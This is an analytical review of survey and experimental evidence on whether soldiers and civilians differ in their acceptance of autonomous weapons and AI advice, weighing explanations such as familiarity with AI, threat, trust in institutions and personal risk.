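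That comparison is weak evidence, though. Each version had between 64 and 110 readers. If individual answers varied by about 25 points, which is plausible on a 100-point scale, differences of less than about 8 points within a sample could be chance. A difference between the two samples' reactions would have to be even larger to rule out chance. The ministry staff's trust score fell by 11 points and the civilians' by 1 to 3, a gap small enough that it could be chance.

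Blame is the exception, with civilians blaming the autonomous drone about 20 points more than the human-operated one and ministry staff blaming it 5 to 8 points less. Verdiesen and colleagues found the ministry result surprising. Perhaps military organisations teach people to look for the responsible commander, so their staff don't think of a machine as something they can blame. In the Georgia Tech survey, respondents with military experience were also the least inclined to hold a robot responsible for its errors. The two surveys asked different questions in different countries and were published twelve years apart, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone.

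In her master's thesis on the same ministry sample, *Agency perception and moral values related to Autonomous Weapons*, Verdiesen (2017) found that the staff attributed qualities like thought, goals and free will more to the autonomous drone than to the human-operated one. She had predicted that they would see the weapon as a mere tool, and had to reject that hypothesis. They seem to have seen the autonomous drone as more of an agent without thinking it more to blame.

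The label "military" also fits the ministry sample poorly, because only 149 of its 239 members were military and the other 90 were civilians who worked for the ministry. Verdiesen and colleagues pooled their answers, so the averages may not describe the soldiers. For example, the autonomous drone's average trust score was 30 across the whole sample. If the civilian staff had averaged 36, the soldiers would have averaged about 26. If the civilian staff had averaged 24, the soldiers would have averaged about 34.

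Verdiesen recruited the ministry sample by emailing about 40 military contacts, who passed the survey on. One version had 32 more respondents than another. She suggests that some people who expected a survey on autonomous weapons may have quit when they got the version with the human-operated drone, though faulty software could also have caused the imbalance. The civilians came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small paid tasks, and were not a Dutch sample. The researchers say the two experiments can't be compared directly. In her thesis, Verdiesen recommends repeating the experiment with a representative sample of Dutch civilians.

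### Polls that report veterans separately

Ordinary opinion polls avoid some of these problems because they include soldiers, veterans and civilians in one national sample. The two American polls that report military respondents separately have opposite results.

In May 2013 YouGov asked 1,000 Americans about the trend towards completely autonomous weapons in war. *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) reports that 55% were opposed, 26% were in favour and 18% were unsure. According to *Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots,' support for new ban* (2013), 73% of active-duty personnel were opposed, as were 63% of veterans and 62% of people with relatives in the armed forces. Opposition was therefore 18 points higher among active-duty personnel than in the whole sample.

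In *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2013), Carpenter writes that supporters' most common reason for favouring the weapons was to protect American troops. But the troops themselves seem to have been less enthusiastic about this form of protection.

But there can't have been many troops in the sample. Fewer than 1% of American adults were on active duty in 2013, so a representative sample of 1,000 would contain about six of them. Even with 20, the troops' 73% would have a margin of error of about 19 points, wide enough to include the national figure. The veterans' figure is more precise, because roughly 90 of the 1,000 would have been veterans. That gives a margin of about 10 points, but their 63% is only 8 points above the national average.

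YouGov polled Americans again in November 2022, asking whether it was morally acceptable for a military AI robot to decide whether to kill someone. Overall, 21% said it was and 58% said it wasn't. Among current and former military personnel, 37% found it acceptable. If about 75 of the 1,000 respondents had served, the 37% figure has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the 16-point gap between them and respondents overall is probably not due to chance.

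Part of the gap arises because military respondents are mostly men, and men were more accepting than women (27% against 16%). Human Security Lab's *Military v. Civilian Attitudes Toward Nuclear Use and Legality* (2024) reports on a sample of 632 serving and former personnel, 90% of them male, and 571 members of the public, 48% of them male. If the personnel in the YouGov poll were also 90% male and answered like other respondents of the same sex, about 26% of them would have found the robots acceptable. The higher share of men therefore accounts for roughly 5 points of the 16-point gap.

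Age works in the opposite direction from sex. Among Americans under 45, 32% found it acceptable for robots to make killing decisions, compared with 13% of older people. In the Human Security Lab's sample, 77% of military respondents were 45 or older, compared with 54% of the public. If the military respondents had answered like other Americans their age, only about 17% would have found the robots acceptable. The effects of sex and age nearly cancel out, which leaves most of the 16-point gap unexplained.

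The two polls may differ because the 2013 sample was too small, or because nine years of drone warfare and better AI changed soldiers' minds. The wording may also matter, because a soldier can find a weapon morally acceptable and still oppose it as unreliable. Soldiers surveyed after American field exercises worried a lot about breakdowns and lost connections, which would fit a group with fewer moral objections and more practical ones. Asking the same people both questions could test whether wording explains the difference.

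People with relatives in the military were somewhat more hostile to the robots than the public was in both polls. In 2022, only 15% of them found the robots acceptable. Pollsters who group service members and their relatives as "military households" would therefore mix two groups that answered very differently in the later poll.

### What a proper comparison needs

More recent research hasn't asked soldiers and civilians the same questions about AI at the same time. Neither Galliott and Wyatt's Australian survey nor Mezzacappa and colleagues' questionnaires for soldiers included civilians, and *What is Human in Judgment?* compares cadets with civilians who answered three years earlier. In 2024, the Human Security Lab asked 750 people with military training and 750 members of the public the same questions within the same few weeks, but those questions were about nuclear weapons.

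A similar survey on AI would be a big improvement on the Georgia Tech data, though even 750 people a side would be too few to detect a small gap. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a 5-point difference when opinion is fairly evenly split, researchers need about 1,600 people in each group. A 12-point difference needs only about 270. Reaching that many soldiers is realistic, as the poll of 818 active-duty personnel shows, but keeping them in a study is harder. The Human Security Lab lost 16% of its military respondents and 24% of its public respondents between its first and second rounds, and uneven losses like these can create or hide a gap.

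The questions also need to mean the same thing to both groups. Using a set of statements that researchers have already tested together, instead of a single question, can make this more likely. Hadlington, Binder and colleagues (2023) developed one such set, the Attitudes toward AI in Defence scale, in *The use of artificial intelligence in a military context*. The British Ministry of Defence sponsored the research.

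Researchers wrote 29 statements that complete the sentence "The use of AI in Defense could…" and asked 1,590 British adults to rate each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They then split the sample in half at random. They used one half to find statements that people tended to answer in similar ways, dropping those that fitted poorly, and the other half to check that the remaining 15 still formed the same pattern.

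Nine of the statements describe benefits, such as saving lives or protecting frontline staff, and six describe harms, such as errors that cause collateral damage. Answers within each group are consistent (reliability is 0.90 for benefits and 0.86 for harms, where 1 would be perfect). The two scores are almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.11, so someone who expects AI to save lives is about as likely as anyone else to expect collateral damage. A single question about being for or against military AI would not reveal this. Soldiers might well score higher than civilians on benefits and no lower on harms.

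Hadlington and colleagues also published average scores by age and sex. Men averaged 3.62 on benefits and 3.68 on harms, and women 3.58 and 3.75, so the British public expected a fair amount of both. A researcher who gave the scale to British soldiers could compare their answers with these civilian scores, although the scores date from April 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

So far only members of the public have taken part in tests of the scale developed by Hadlington and colleagues. Before comparing averages, researchers would have to check that answers to its statements relate to one another in the same way among soldiers as among civilians. Some statements invite different interpretations. "Be used to spy on us" presumably sounds different to someone who works in military intelligence. The scale also names no particular weapon, so that it won't become outdated as the technology changes,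 but a signals officer may picture software that sorts radio intercepts while a civilian pictures a killer robot.

The scale would also miss much of what people disagree about when machines use force. Two of the statements the researchers dropped were that AI could override essential human input in critical situations and that it could be morally wrong. They had good statistical reasons, since neither fitted neatly with one group of statements. But the remaining statements measure the consequences people expect, not whether they want a person to make the decision.

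A good survey would therefore combine the scale with specific scenarios like the Dutch convoy, including one in which a supervisor can stop the machine. It would also ask about a human soldier or a piloted drone, since only those answers showed that 7 of Georgia Tech's 12 points had nothing to do with autonomy. It would report results for serving personnel, veterans and civilian defence staff separately.

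Whether to adjust for age and sex depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know if military service changes people's minds should compare soldiers with civilians of the same age, sex and education. A minister who wants to know how much soldiers and voters disagree needs the unadjusted gap, because the army that would use the weapons is mostly male.

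## Does familiarity with AI explain the gap?

Soldiers and civilians might answer differently because they know different amounts about AI. The usual view is that familiarity breeds trust, so the group that knows AI better will delegate more to it. The rival view is that people who know AI well also know where it fails, so they delegate less. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found the second pattern among consumers, with those who understood AI less typically keener on it, apparently because it seemed magical to them.

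Familiarity with AI can explain a gap between soldiers and civilians only if one group has more of it and it changes what people accept or do. West Point cadets clearly know more about AI than civilians their age. There is much less evidence that this knowledge is why they behave differently.

### Familiarity and support for autonomous weapons

In *Adopting AI*, Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues (2023) asked 1,000 American adults in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020 how much they supported autonomous cars, surgery, cyber defence and weapons, on a scale from 1 (very unsupportive) to 4 (very supportive). Weapons had the lowest average support in both years, and that average fell from 2.20 to 2.03.

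In 2020 the researchers also scored people from 0 to 5 on their use and knowledge of AI. Going from a low to a high score raised support by 9% for cars, 10% for surgery and 6% for cyber defence, but made no significant difference for weapons. The researchers suggest that Americans hear about autonomous weapons from films and campaigners but never use them, so their experience with other AI doesn't change their views on these weapons.

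One part of the score, using AI at home or at work, was associated with more support for weapons. Answering quiz questions about AI correctly was not associated with more support for any of the four technologies. These results are consistent with people who like AI choosing to use it, and also with people coming to like AI by using it.

About 11% of each year's sample, or roughly 110 people, had served in the armed forces. They were not significantly more supportive of autonomous weapons or cyber defence than other respondents. With a group that small, the surveys could easily have missed a gap of less than roughly 0.2 points if answers varied by about 0.9 points. Still, the results show no sign of the large gap that YouGov found in 2022.

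According to the paper's subtitle, familiarity breeds "both trust and contempt", but the evidence for contempt is weaker. Over 60% of people who had used ride-hailing apps, and so were used to letting a stranger drive, supported autonomous cars, compared with 42% of those who had never used the apps. People with a driving licence were slightly less supportive than those without one, but that difference could be due to chance. If people do resist handing over a job they know how to do, soldiers might be warier than civilians of machines that aim and fire, however much they know about AI. Horowitz and colleagues didn't test this on soldiers.

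### How reliance on advice changes with knowledge

What people say about AI in a survey may differ from how they treat its advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this with 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. They expected both versions of the familiarity hypothesis to be partly right. They predicted that people who know nothing about AI would distrust it, people who know a little would be overconfident (the Dunning-Kruger effect) and rely on it too much, and people who know a lot would rely on it about as much as it deserves.

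Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and its tail. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned after each whether they were right. Then they identified ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features partly or wholly hidden.

After most answers, participants received a message from a supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, who had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. The message identified the aircraft, correctly or incorrectly at random. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

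Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge, experience and familiarity with AI into an index from 0 to 1. Other things being equal, people at the bottom of the index changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time. This rate peaked at 25% partway up the index and fell to 16% at the top.

This is the predicted shape, but the evidence for the fall at the top is weaker than the evidence for the rise. The 16% appears to be the model's prediction for a perfect score of 1, and the highest score anyone achieved was 0.86. At 0.86 the published equation gives about 19%, almost the same as for people who know nothing. The average score was 0.23, and few people scored close to 0.86.

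A bigger problem is that changing an answer can be the right choice, as when someone misidentifies the plane and switches after correct advice. Horowitz and Kahn offer some evidence that knowledge helps people tell good advice from bad. Among participants who had done poorly in practice, they looked at cases where AI advice turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. For people with the least AI background, about half of these changes were improvements, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most.

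The researchers' own follow-up at West Point suggests there was reason to expect military personnel to identify aircraft differently from the public. They had justified surveying the public partly by saying there was no such reason.

### Cadets and civilians at the same task

*What is Human in Judgment?* gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. The researchers compared the cadets with the 702 people from the original 9,000 who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Both groups averaged about 22 years old.

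The cadets knew far more about AI. They averaged 0.41 on a reweighted version of the index, compared with 0.25 for the civilians. They also did better on the quiz, where 14% got both questions entirely right, compared with only 25 of 9,000 people (about 0.3%) in the original survey.

The table shows net agreement with five statements about AI, which is the percentage who agreed minus the percentage who disagreed.

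| Statement | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| AI has many beneficial applications | +87.7 | +72.5 |
| AI is exciting | +79.5 | +61.6 |
| AI is dangerous | +36.2 | +16.2 |
| AI is sinister | −32.8 | +6.9 |
| AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans | −6.9 | +26.6 |

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) treats these net figures as shares of people when it reports that "about twice as many" cadets worried about AI's dangers. A net figure is the percentage who agreed minus the percentage who disagreed, so +36.2 could mean that about 68% agreed and 32% disagreed, or that about 40% agreed and 4% disagreed.

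The cadets were both more enthusiastic and more doubtful than the civilians, which gives some support to both versions of the familiarity hypothesis. Enthusiasm about AI's benefits was the best predictor of support for military AI in the nine-country civilian survey, so these cadets might support more military uses of AI than civilians do while trusting each recommendation less. But the civilians answered in 2022, and by 2025 almost any student had seen a chatbot make something up, which may account for some of the cadets' doubts about accuracy.

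The cadets also changed their answers less often than civilians did. They changed them 6.5% of the time when the advice came from an AI and 6.1% when it came from a human analyst, compared with 12.1% and 11.1% for civilians. The paper's summary tables give rates about twice as high for both groups, so the comparison between groups is more reliable than the percentages themselves.

If cadets were wary of AI because they understood it, they should have differed from civilians mainly over AI advice. They differed almost as much over human advice:

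gap after AI advice − gap after human advice = (12.1 − 6.5) − (11.1 − 6.1) = 0.6 points

So most of the difference comes from a general reluctance among cadets to change their minds. The same subtraction removed more than half of the Georgia Tech gap over autonomous robots, and it removes nearly all of the gap here.

### How often did each group follow bad advice?

Cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as civilians. The researchers used only the easier rounds, where people could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves. The last two columns are estimates that assume the advice was wrong in half the trials.

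| | Trials with AI advice | Followed wrong advice | "Rejected" correct advice | Followed, as a share of wrong-advice trials | "Rejected", as a share of correct-advice trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians | 1,592 | 143 (9.0%) | 718 (45.1%) | 18% | 90% |
| Cadets | 516 | 20 (3.9%) | 229 (44.4%) | 8% | 89% |

*What is Human in Judgment?* gives two pairs of figures for following wrong advice, 9.0% against 3.9% and 18.2% against 8.3%. The first pair divides by every trial with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. The second comes from a statistical model that uses only the 870 wrong-advice trials with complete data and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The second pair is the better measure of how often wrong advice misleads people. The ratio between the groups is similar in both pairs.

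The figures for algorithm aversion are much less trustworthy. The paper reports that the two groups rejected correct advice equally often, and that rejecting good advice was far more common than accepting bad advice. Its counts imply that cadets rejected 229 of the 258 correct recommendations they received, or about 89%. That can't be right, because the cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, so most of them must often have had the right answer before the AI agreed with them. Even if they had been guessing, they would have disagreed with only about 129 of the recommendations.

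The likely explanation is that the researchers counted anyone who didn't change their answer as having rejected the advice, including people who already agreed with it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, makes the related point that whether someone's answer matches the AI's doesn't show how the advice influenced them.

A correct count might show a real difference between the groups. If people's first answers were as accurate as during practice (77% for cadets and 52% for civilians), cadets would have started with a wrong answer in about 60 of their correct-advice trials and fixed 29 of them, roughly half. Civilians would have started with a wrong answer in about 380 and fixed 78, or one in five. Cadets would then be much better at taking good advice as well as at resisting bad advice.

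But the real rounds had a time limit, so first answers were probably less accurate than in the practice rounds. If the cadets' accuracy fell to 60%, they would have fixed only about 28%, and most of the difference would disappear. The survey recorded every first answer, so its data could settle this.

The same coding probably understates how easily civilians were misled. Someone who misidentified the aircraft and then received matching wrong advice seems to count as having resisted that advice, and civilians probably made more of these initial mistakes.

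### Is it knowledge of AI?

In the model of trials where the advice was wrong, cadets had about 60% lower odds of following it than civilians. Neither AI background nor attitudes to AI made a detectable difference once the model accounted for cadet status. If cadets resisted bad advice because they knew more about AI, adjusting for that knowledge should have shrunk the gap between them and civilians, but the gap was about 10 points both before and after the adjustments.

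This isn't a decisive test. The model allows AI background only a straight-line effect, although Horowitz and Kahn predicted one that rises and then falls, and a curve like that can look flat when someone fits a straight line to it. *What is Human in Judgment?* argues that the cadets are further along the curve, past the point of overconfidence. But the curve from the first experiment peaks in different places depending on how it is drawn. The raw rates peak near the average score of 0.22, which puts the typical cadet (0.41) past the peak. In the regression, the part of the equation that concerns AI background is:

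change in log-odds of switching = 1.289 × index − 1.547 × index²

The curve peaks at 1.289 / (2 × 1.547) ≈ 0.42, which puts the typical cadet at the point where reliance on AI is greatest. The later study gave knowledge more weight in the index, so the scores aren't exactly comparable. Either way, the curve is weak evidence that cadets know enough to have become cautious.

Other differences between the groups could account for some of the gap. The civilians came from nine countries, so only about 78 were American if they were spread evenly, and national differences in trust could be mistaken for an effect of military training. Sex probably explains little of the gap. Women made up 57% of the civilians and 28% of the cadets, and in the first experiment women changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often than men. That would explain about one point of the nine-point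 difference in overall switching (23% against 14%).

The three-year interval is harder to dismiss. The researchers argue that identifying aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology, and that most people still know little about AI. The first point is true of identifying aircraft but not of responding to the advice, because a message from "an AI algorithm" probably meant something different to a student in 2022. But the interval can't easily explain why cadets also resisted human analysts.

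### Skill at the task

The most striking difference is in practice accuracy. Civilians got 52% right, barely above the 50% expected from guessing between two possible answers. Many of them either hadn't grasped the task or weren't trying. Someone who is guessing has much less reason to defend a first answer against a colleague who claims extensive training than a cadet who has matched the wings and tail to the guide.

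The researchers adjusted for practice scores and found no effect, which counts against this explanation. But the scores covered only five aircraft, and such a crude measure of skill usually hides part of an effect. The researchers could check this by comparing cadets only with civilians who got at least four practice aircraft right.

Studies outside the military also suggest that skill at a task partly protects people from bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with a simulated AI's help. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

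*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compares tutors with people from an online panel on decisions about teaching. When the AI gave only a wrong label, tutors answered wrongly 66% of the time and the panel 75.5%. Without AI suggestions, the two groups did not differ significantly, so the tutors' advantage appeared only when the AI gave bad advice. This is a fair parallel to the cadets, though the tutors were often misled too.

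### Knowing the particular system

Knowledge of a specific system may matter more than general knowledge of AI. Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser had been through extensive testing and 4.6% when it was still in testing. Civilians changed theirs at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). In the full sample of 9,000, testing did matter, but mainly to people who already trusted AI more than average.

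*Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes two experiments that Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross ran with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, who used a replica of a real AI targeting aid. Shereshevsky summarises the work in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The difference disappeared when participants had more detailed information.

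The three researchers call this algorithm aversion and report no sign of automation bias. Whether the extra caution was a mistake depends on how reliable the software is, and preferring a human source isn't the same as rejecting correct advice. The effect of the extra detail is more useful here, because participants needed reasons for one recommendation, not lessons in machine learning. A reader's summary under Schneier (2026) reports that in *AI for Military Support*, technological literacy was associated with participants' certainty, while vengefulness, conservative politics and being male were associated with approving more strikes.

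Unlike the American cadets, the Israeli personnel responded differently to human and machine advice. The stakes may explain this, since the cadets were identifying an aircraft and the Israelis were deciding whether to kill people. The war college officers in Lushenko's study also reacted more to civilian casualties than to anything else about a system.

### Can training close the gap?

The Defense One headline attributes the cadets' results to training, but *What is Human in Judgment?* didn't test the effect of training. All the cadets were at West Point, so there were no untrained cadets to compare them with. They may already have been careful and attentive to detail when they arrived, since those traits would help anyone get into a selective academy. According to the paper, the study can't prove that training was the cause. Michael Horowitz, one of its researchers, told Defense One that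 the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

Training is probably not enough. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, argue that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users into obvious errors, and that organisations need better design and procedures as well as training. Trained crews made opposite mistakes in two disasters. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries, whose crews tended to leave the automated settings in charge, were involved in two accidents that killed three people. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the ship's combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian.

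West Point could easily test the effect of training, because every cadet takes the international relations course from which the researchers recruited. If a random half of the class learned how decision aids fail before doing the aircraft task and the other half learned it afterwards, any difference between the groups would be due to the lesson. In some rounds, a human analyst would need to give the advice, to show whether the lesson made cadets better judges of AI or just harder to persuade.

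## Do threat, trust in institutions, personal risk or self-selection explain the gap?

None of the four explains the gap on its own. News that rivals are building AI weapons raises American support for them by about 15 percentage points, but there is little sign that soldiers feel more threatened than civilians or react more strongly to the same threat. Self-selection is the strongest candidate, though the easily measured differences between people who join the armed forces and those who don't account for only a few points. Personal risk seems to make soldiers warier of machines that fight close to them, which would shrink the gap or reverse it. Trust in institutions could matter a lot, but almost nobody has measured it.

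As with familiarity, a factor can explain the gap only if it changes what people accept and soldiers and civilians differ on it. Its effect must also match the direction of the gap, which varies between surveys. The military group was keener on autonomous robots in the Georgia Tech survey, but active-duty personnel were more hostile in the 2013 YouGov poll. If one factor makes soldiers keener and another makes them warier, the two could largely cancel out, leaving a small gap that changes from survey to survey.

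### Threat

If threat explains the gap, people should accept more delegation when an enemy has AI weapons, and soldiers should either see more danger than civilians or react more strongly to the same danger. Plenty of evidence supports the first prediction.

An early experiment by Michael Horowitz found that American opposition to autonomous weapons depends on context. In his baseline version, 48% opposed the weapons and 38% supported them, according to Charli Carpenter's critique, *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). Support rose when the text made the weapons seem more necessary, for example to protect American troops (Horowitz, *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, 2016). In a talk covered by a student newspaper, he said that moral qualms go away once adversaries are developing and deploying the technology (The Colgate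 Maroon-News, *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*).

Two American polls asked directly about adversaries. Brookings, a Washington think tank, surveyed 2,000 internet users in August 2018. Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults in April and May 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that works on American competitiveness in AI. Vigers and Lall report the Gallup results in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*.

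| Question | Support | Oppose | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings 2018: develop AI for warfare | 30% | 39% | 32% |
| Brookings 2018: the same, if adversaries are already doing so | 45% | 25% | 30% |
| Gallup 2025: develop AI-enabled autonomous weapons | 39% | 48% | 13% |
| Gallup 2025: the same, if other nations develop them first | 53% | 32% | 15% |

Support rose by 15 points in one poll and 14 in the other. The share with no opinion hardly changed, so the net gain came from opponents. According to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), 25% of Gallup's respondents strongly supported the weapons when other countries had them, 13 points more than before.

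These polls probably exaggerate the effect. Brookings put its two questions to the same people one after the other, which can lead respondents to think that the one fact added in the second question ought to matter. Neither poll mentioned civilian deaths. Carpenter cites research by Brian Rathbun and Rachel Stein, who found that people's willingness to break the norm against nuclear first use depended greatly on how many civilians would die. A question about Chinese autonomous weapons that also mentioned civilian deaths might produce a much smaller rise.

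The newer test avoids the problem of back-to-back questions by giving different information to different people. *AI on the Battlefield* reports an experiment within a survey of 2,500 Americans, in which support for lethal autonomous weapons rose when respondents learned that rivals were already developing them, and also when they learned that allies were. An ally's weapons are not a threat, so fear can't be the whole explanation. People may take an ally's programme as a sign that the weapons are respectable or that they work, or they may not want their country to fall behind anyone.

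Threat also has a limited effect on support. In their 2018 and 2020 surveys, Horowitz and colleagues found the most support for autonomous weapons when the question described a situation that was very important to American national security. Average support rose from 2.03 to 2.31 on a scale from 1 to 4, but the average respondent was still slightly opposed, since the midpoint is 2.5.

It is hard to show that soldiers and civilians differ in how much threat they perceive. In the Gallup survey, 87% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within twenty years. This belief was common across demographic groups, yet men, Republicans and older people were more supportive of AI weapons than women, Democrats and younger people. Something other than fear of a foreign AI attack must explain those differences in support, and the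 same could easily be true of soldiers and civilians.

Zwald and Berejikian come closest to directly comparing threat perception, because they asked both officers and the public where national security was heading over the next decade. But they didn't ask about AI, so their survey can't show whether officers who expect a war with China are more supportive of autonomous weapons. The Finnish and American officer surveys also gave conflicting results on how much an adversary's use of AI matters.

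Soldiers might instead react more strongly than civilians to the same threat. Nobody has run the adversary experiment on both groups, but the political scientist Joshua Kertzer has collected 162 comparisons from studies that ran the same experiment on ordinary people and on political elites, including politicians, civil servants and military officers. After a correction for running so many tests, the two groups reacted significantly differently in only 19 comparisons (12%), according to *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022).

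On that record, soldiers would probably react to a rival's weapons much as civilians do. But Guntermann and Lenz found that most of the experiments barely moved anyone, and two groups that both ignore a text will look alike. Of the 139 effects they kept after dropping placebos and non-political questions, only 28 were significant among the public. In those 28, elites reacted differently 43% of the time. News about adversaries clearly moves the public, so those 28 are the better comparison. The 43% is probably too high, though, because some of the 28 effects will have been large among the public by chance, and elites would be unlikely to show the same chance result. The true chance of a different reaction is probably somewhere between the two figures, which leaves the question open.

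### Trust in institutions

People may accept more delegation if they trust the institution that tests, buys and commands the machine. If so, soldiers would be more willing to delegate than civilians because they know the testers and commanders, or at least work for the same organisation. To check this, researchers would need to measure each person's trust in their own armed forces and see whether the gap is smaller between soldiers and civilians with equal trust.

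No survey of attitudes to AI weapons seems to have done this. Jungherr and colleagues measured trust in major powers such as Russia and the United States, which are foreign to most of their respondents. The machine learning researchers surveyed in 2019 trusted the American military less than the public did, and most of them opposed working on lethal autonomous weapons. But they also knew more about AI than the public and were asked about their own profession.

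Trends over time offer a rough test of whether trust in the armed forces drives acceptance of AI weapons. In the Reagan Foundation's *National Defense Survey* (2025), a poll of 2,507 American adults, 49% had a lot of trust in the armed forces, down 21 points from 2018, according to MEAWW's *Americans push for US global leadership but question military ability*. Trust fell in all parties and age groups and among both sexes. If trust drives acceptance, acceptance should have fallen too.

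The Brookings and Gallup polls happen to cover the same period. Counting only people with an opinion, support was:

- 43% in 2018 and 45% in 2025 without a mention of adversaries
- 64% in 2018 and 62% in 2025 with one

A large loss of trust coincided with almost no change in support. This is weak evidence, because the two pollsters used different wording and sampling methods, and ChatGPT was released between the polls. Greater familiarity with AI could have raised support while distrust lowered it. Still, the comparison makes it harder to argue that trust in the armed forces is the main influence on civilian support.

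Soldiers may still respond differently to what their own institution tells them. In the West Point aircraft experiment, the label saying how far the adviser had been tested mattered to the cadets and hardly at all to the civilians, as one would expect if soldiers have more faith in testing. However, the text didn't say who had done the testing, and the cadets might also have reacted more to the label because they read more carefully. A better version would tell some people that the army had certified the system and others that the manufacturer or an independent laboratory had.

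Trust in "the institution" may also be too broad a concept. *Twice the Citizen* uses three surveys of American military personnel, including one of 2,901 officers in 1998–99, to study those who regard military culture as superior to civilian culture. They were more likely to see civilian political leaders as illegitimate and to favour actions that undermine civilian control. Such an officer could fully trust the army's weapons testing but distrust the politicians who decide when to use the weapons. Whether that officer accepts an autonomous weapon in a survey may depend on whether the questions bring to mind the testing or the politicians.

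Civilians' trust in the military could even narrow the gap. *Armies and Influence*, by Jost and Kertzer, reports two conjoint experiments in which the American public deferred more to elites with military backgrounds than to others, even on non-military subjects. If generals recommend a weapon, civilians who trust them will tend to move towards their view. Trust would then produce a large gap only where officers and generals disagree, or where the armed forces have said nothing in public.

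The direction of cause is also uncertain. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) varied how autonomous a system was and measured how much Americans trusted it, treating trust as a result of autonomy. If people distrust a weapon because it is autonomous, their distrust is part of the attitude to be explained, and a correlation between distrust and opposition does not show that one caused the other.

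### Personal risk and blame

Autonomous weapons can protect soldiers by replacing them, or expose them to the machine's mistakes by fighting beside them. Civilians rarely face either situation. If personal risk shapes attitudes, soldiers should welcome machines that replace them and distrust machines that shoot near them, and distrust them more the closer the shooting gets.

Civilians care a good deal about the risk to soldiers. In a survey by the think tank CNAS, 23% of Americans would shoot down an enemy aircraft in response to losing a drone, but 64% would do so in response to losing a crewed aircraft (CNAS's *Proliferated Drones*). Concern for soldiers also explained most of the support for autonomous weapons in Carpenter's 2013 poll, and few supporters mentioned civilians in the war zone.

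The best evidence on the second kind of risk concerns drones with human pilots. Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider interviewed and surveyed about 450 American troops who direct or help direct air strikes from the ground. They asked whether these troops would rather have a crewed aircraft or a drone overhead in various situations. They wanted to know what drives the preference and took no position on whether it was correct. *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (Macdonald and Schneider 2018) distinguishes confidence, the belief that a drone can complete a mission, from trust, the willingness to use one.

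Almost 90% of respondents preferred a crewed aircraft when the enemy was close and the risk of friendly fire was high. When both the aircrew and the troops on the ground were in great danger, 63% preferred one. In interviews, controllers said they would take one crewed A-10, a ground-attack plane that many soldiers love, over ten remotely piloted aircraft. Macdonald and Schneider concluded that the troops wanted a pilot with "skin in the game".

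As predicted, respondents preferred the crewed aircraft most strongly when a mistake was most likely to kill them. Most of them knew that a human also pilots the Reaper drone, so the study doesn't measure reluctance to let machines decide. The results suggest that troops under fire want whoever makes the decision to be nearby and sharing the danger, and an autonomous weapon has nobody in that position.

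In *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones*, Askonas and Howard (2018) criticized the study because they thought most respondents had never worked with armed drones. They also doubted that danger makes pilots more helpful. One controller had said that frightened pilots don't come, and a pilot on a base far away has no reason to be frightened. They counted one documented case of a drone strike hitting American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan and dozens involving crewed aircraft, though there were also more crewed aircraft.

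Another critic attributed the distrust to engineering. A drone's crew sees the battlefield through a narrow camera view, while someone looking out of a cockpit sees far more, according to Foreign Affairs' *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018). On this account, better sensors would remove part of the distrust without anyone sharing the risk. The question about ten remotely piloted A-10s was meant to separate the effect of the pilot from that of the aircraft, but it can't fully do so because a remote A-10 pilot would have the same narrow view.

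Macdonald and Schneider had data on the experience argument. On average, drones accounted for only 20% of the strikes that respondents had controlled. Respondents with more drone experience than average were slightly more favourable to drones, but a difference of that size would appear by chance about three times in ten. Among controllers who had more than average contact with drone crews, the share that preferred drones or had no preference roughly doubled. This is what the critics expected, but it would appear by chance about one time in nine, which falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Controllers also rarely met the crew beforehand, doing so 12% of the time with crewed aircraft and 6% with drones.

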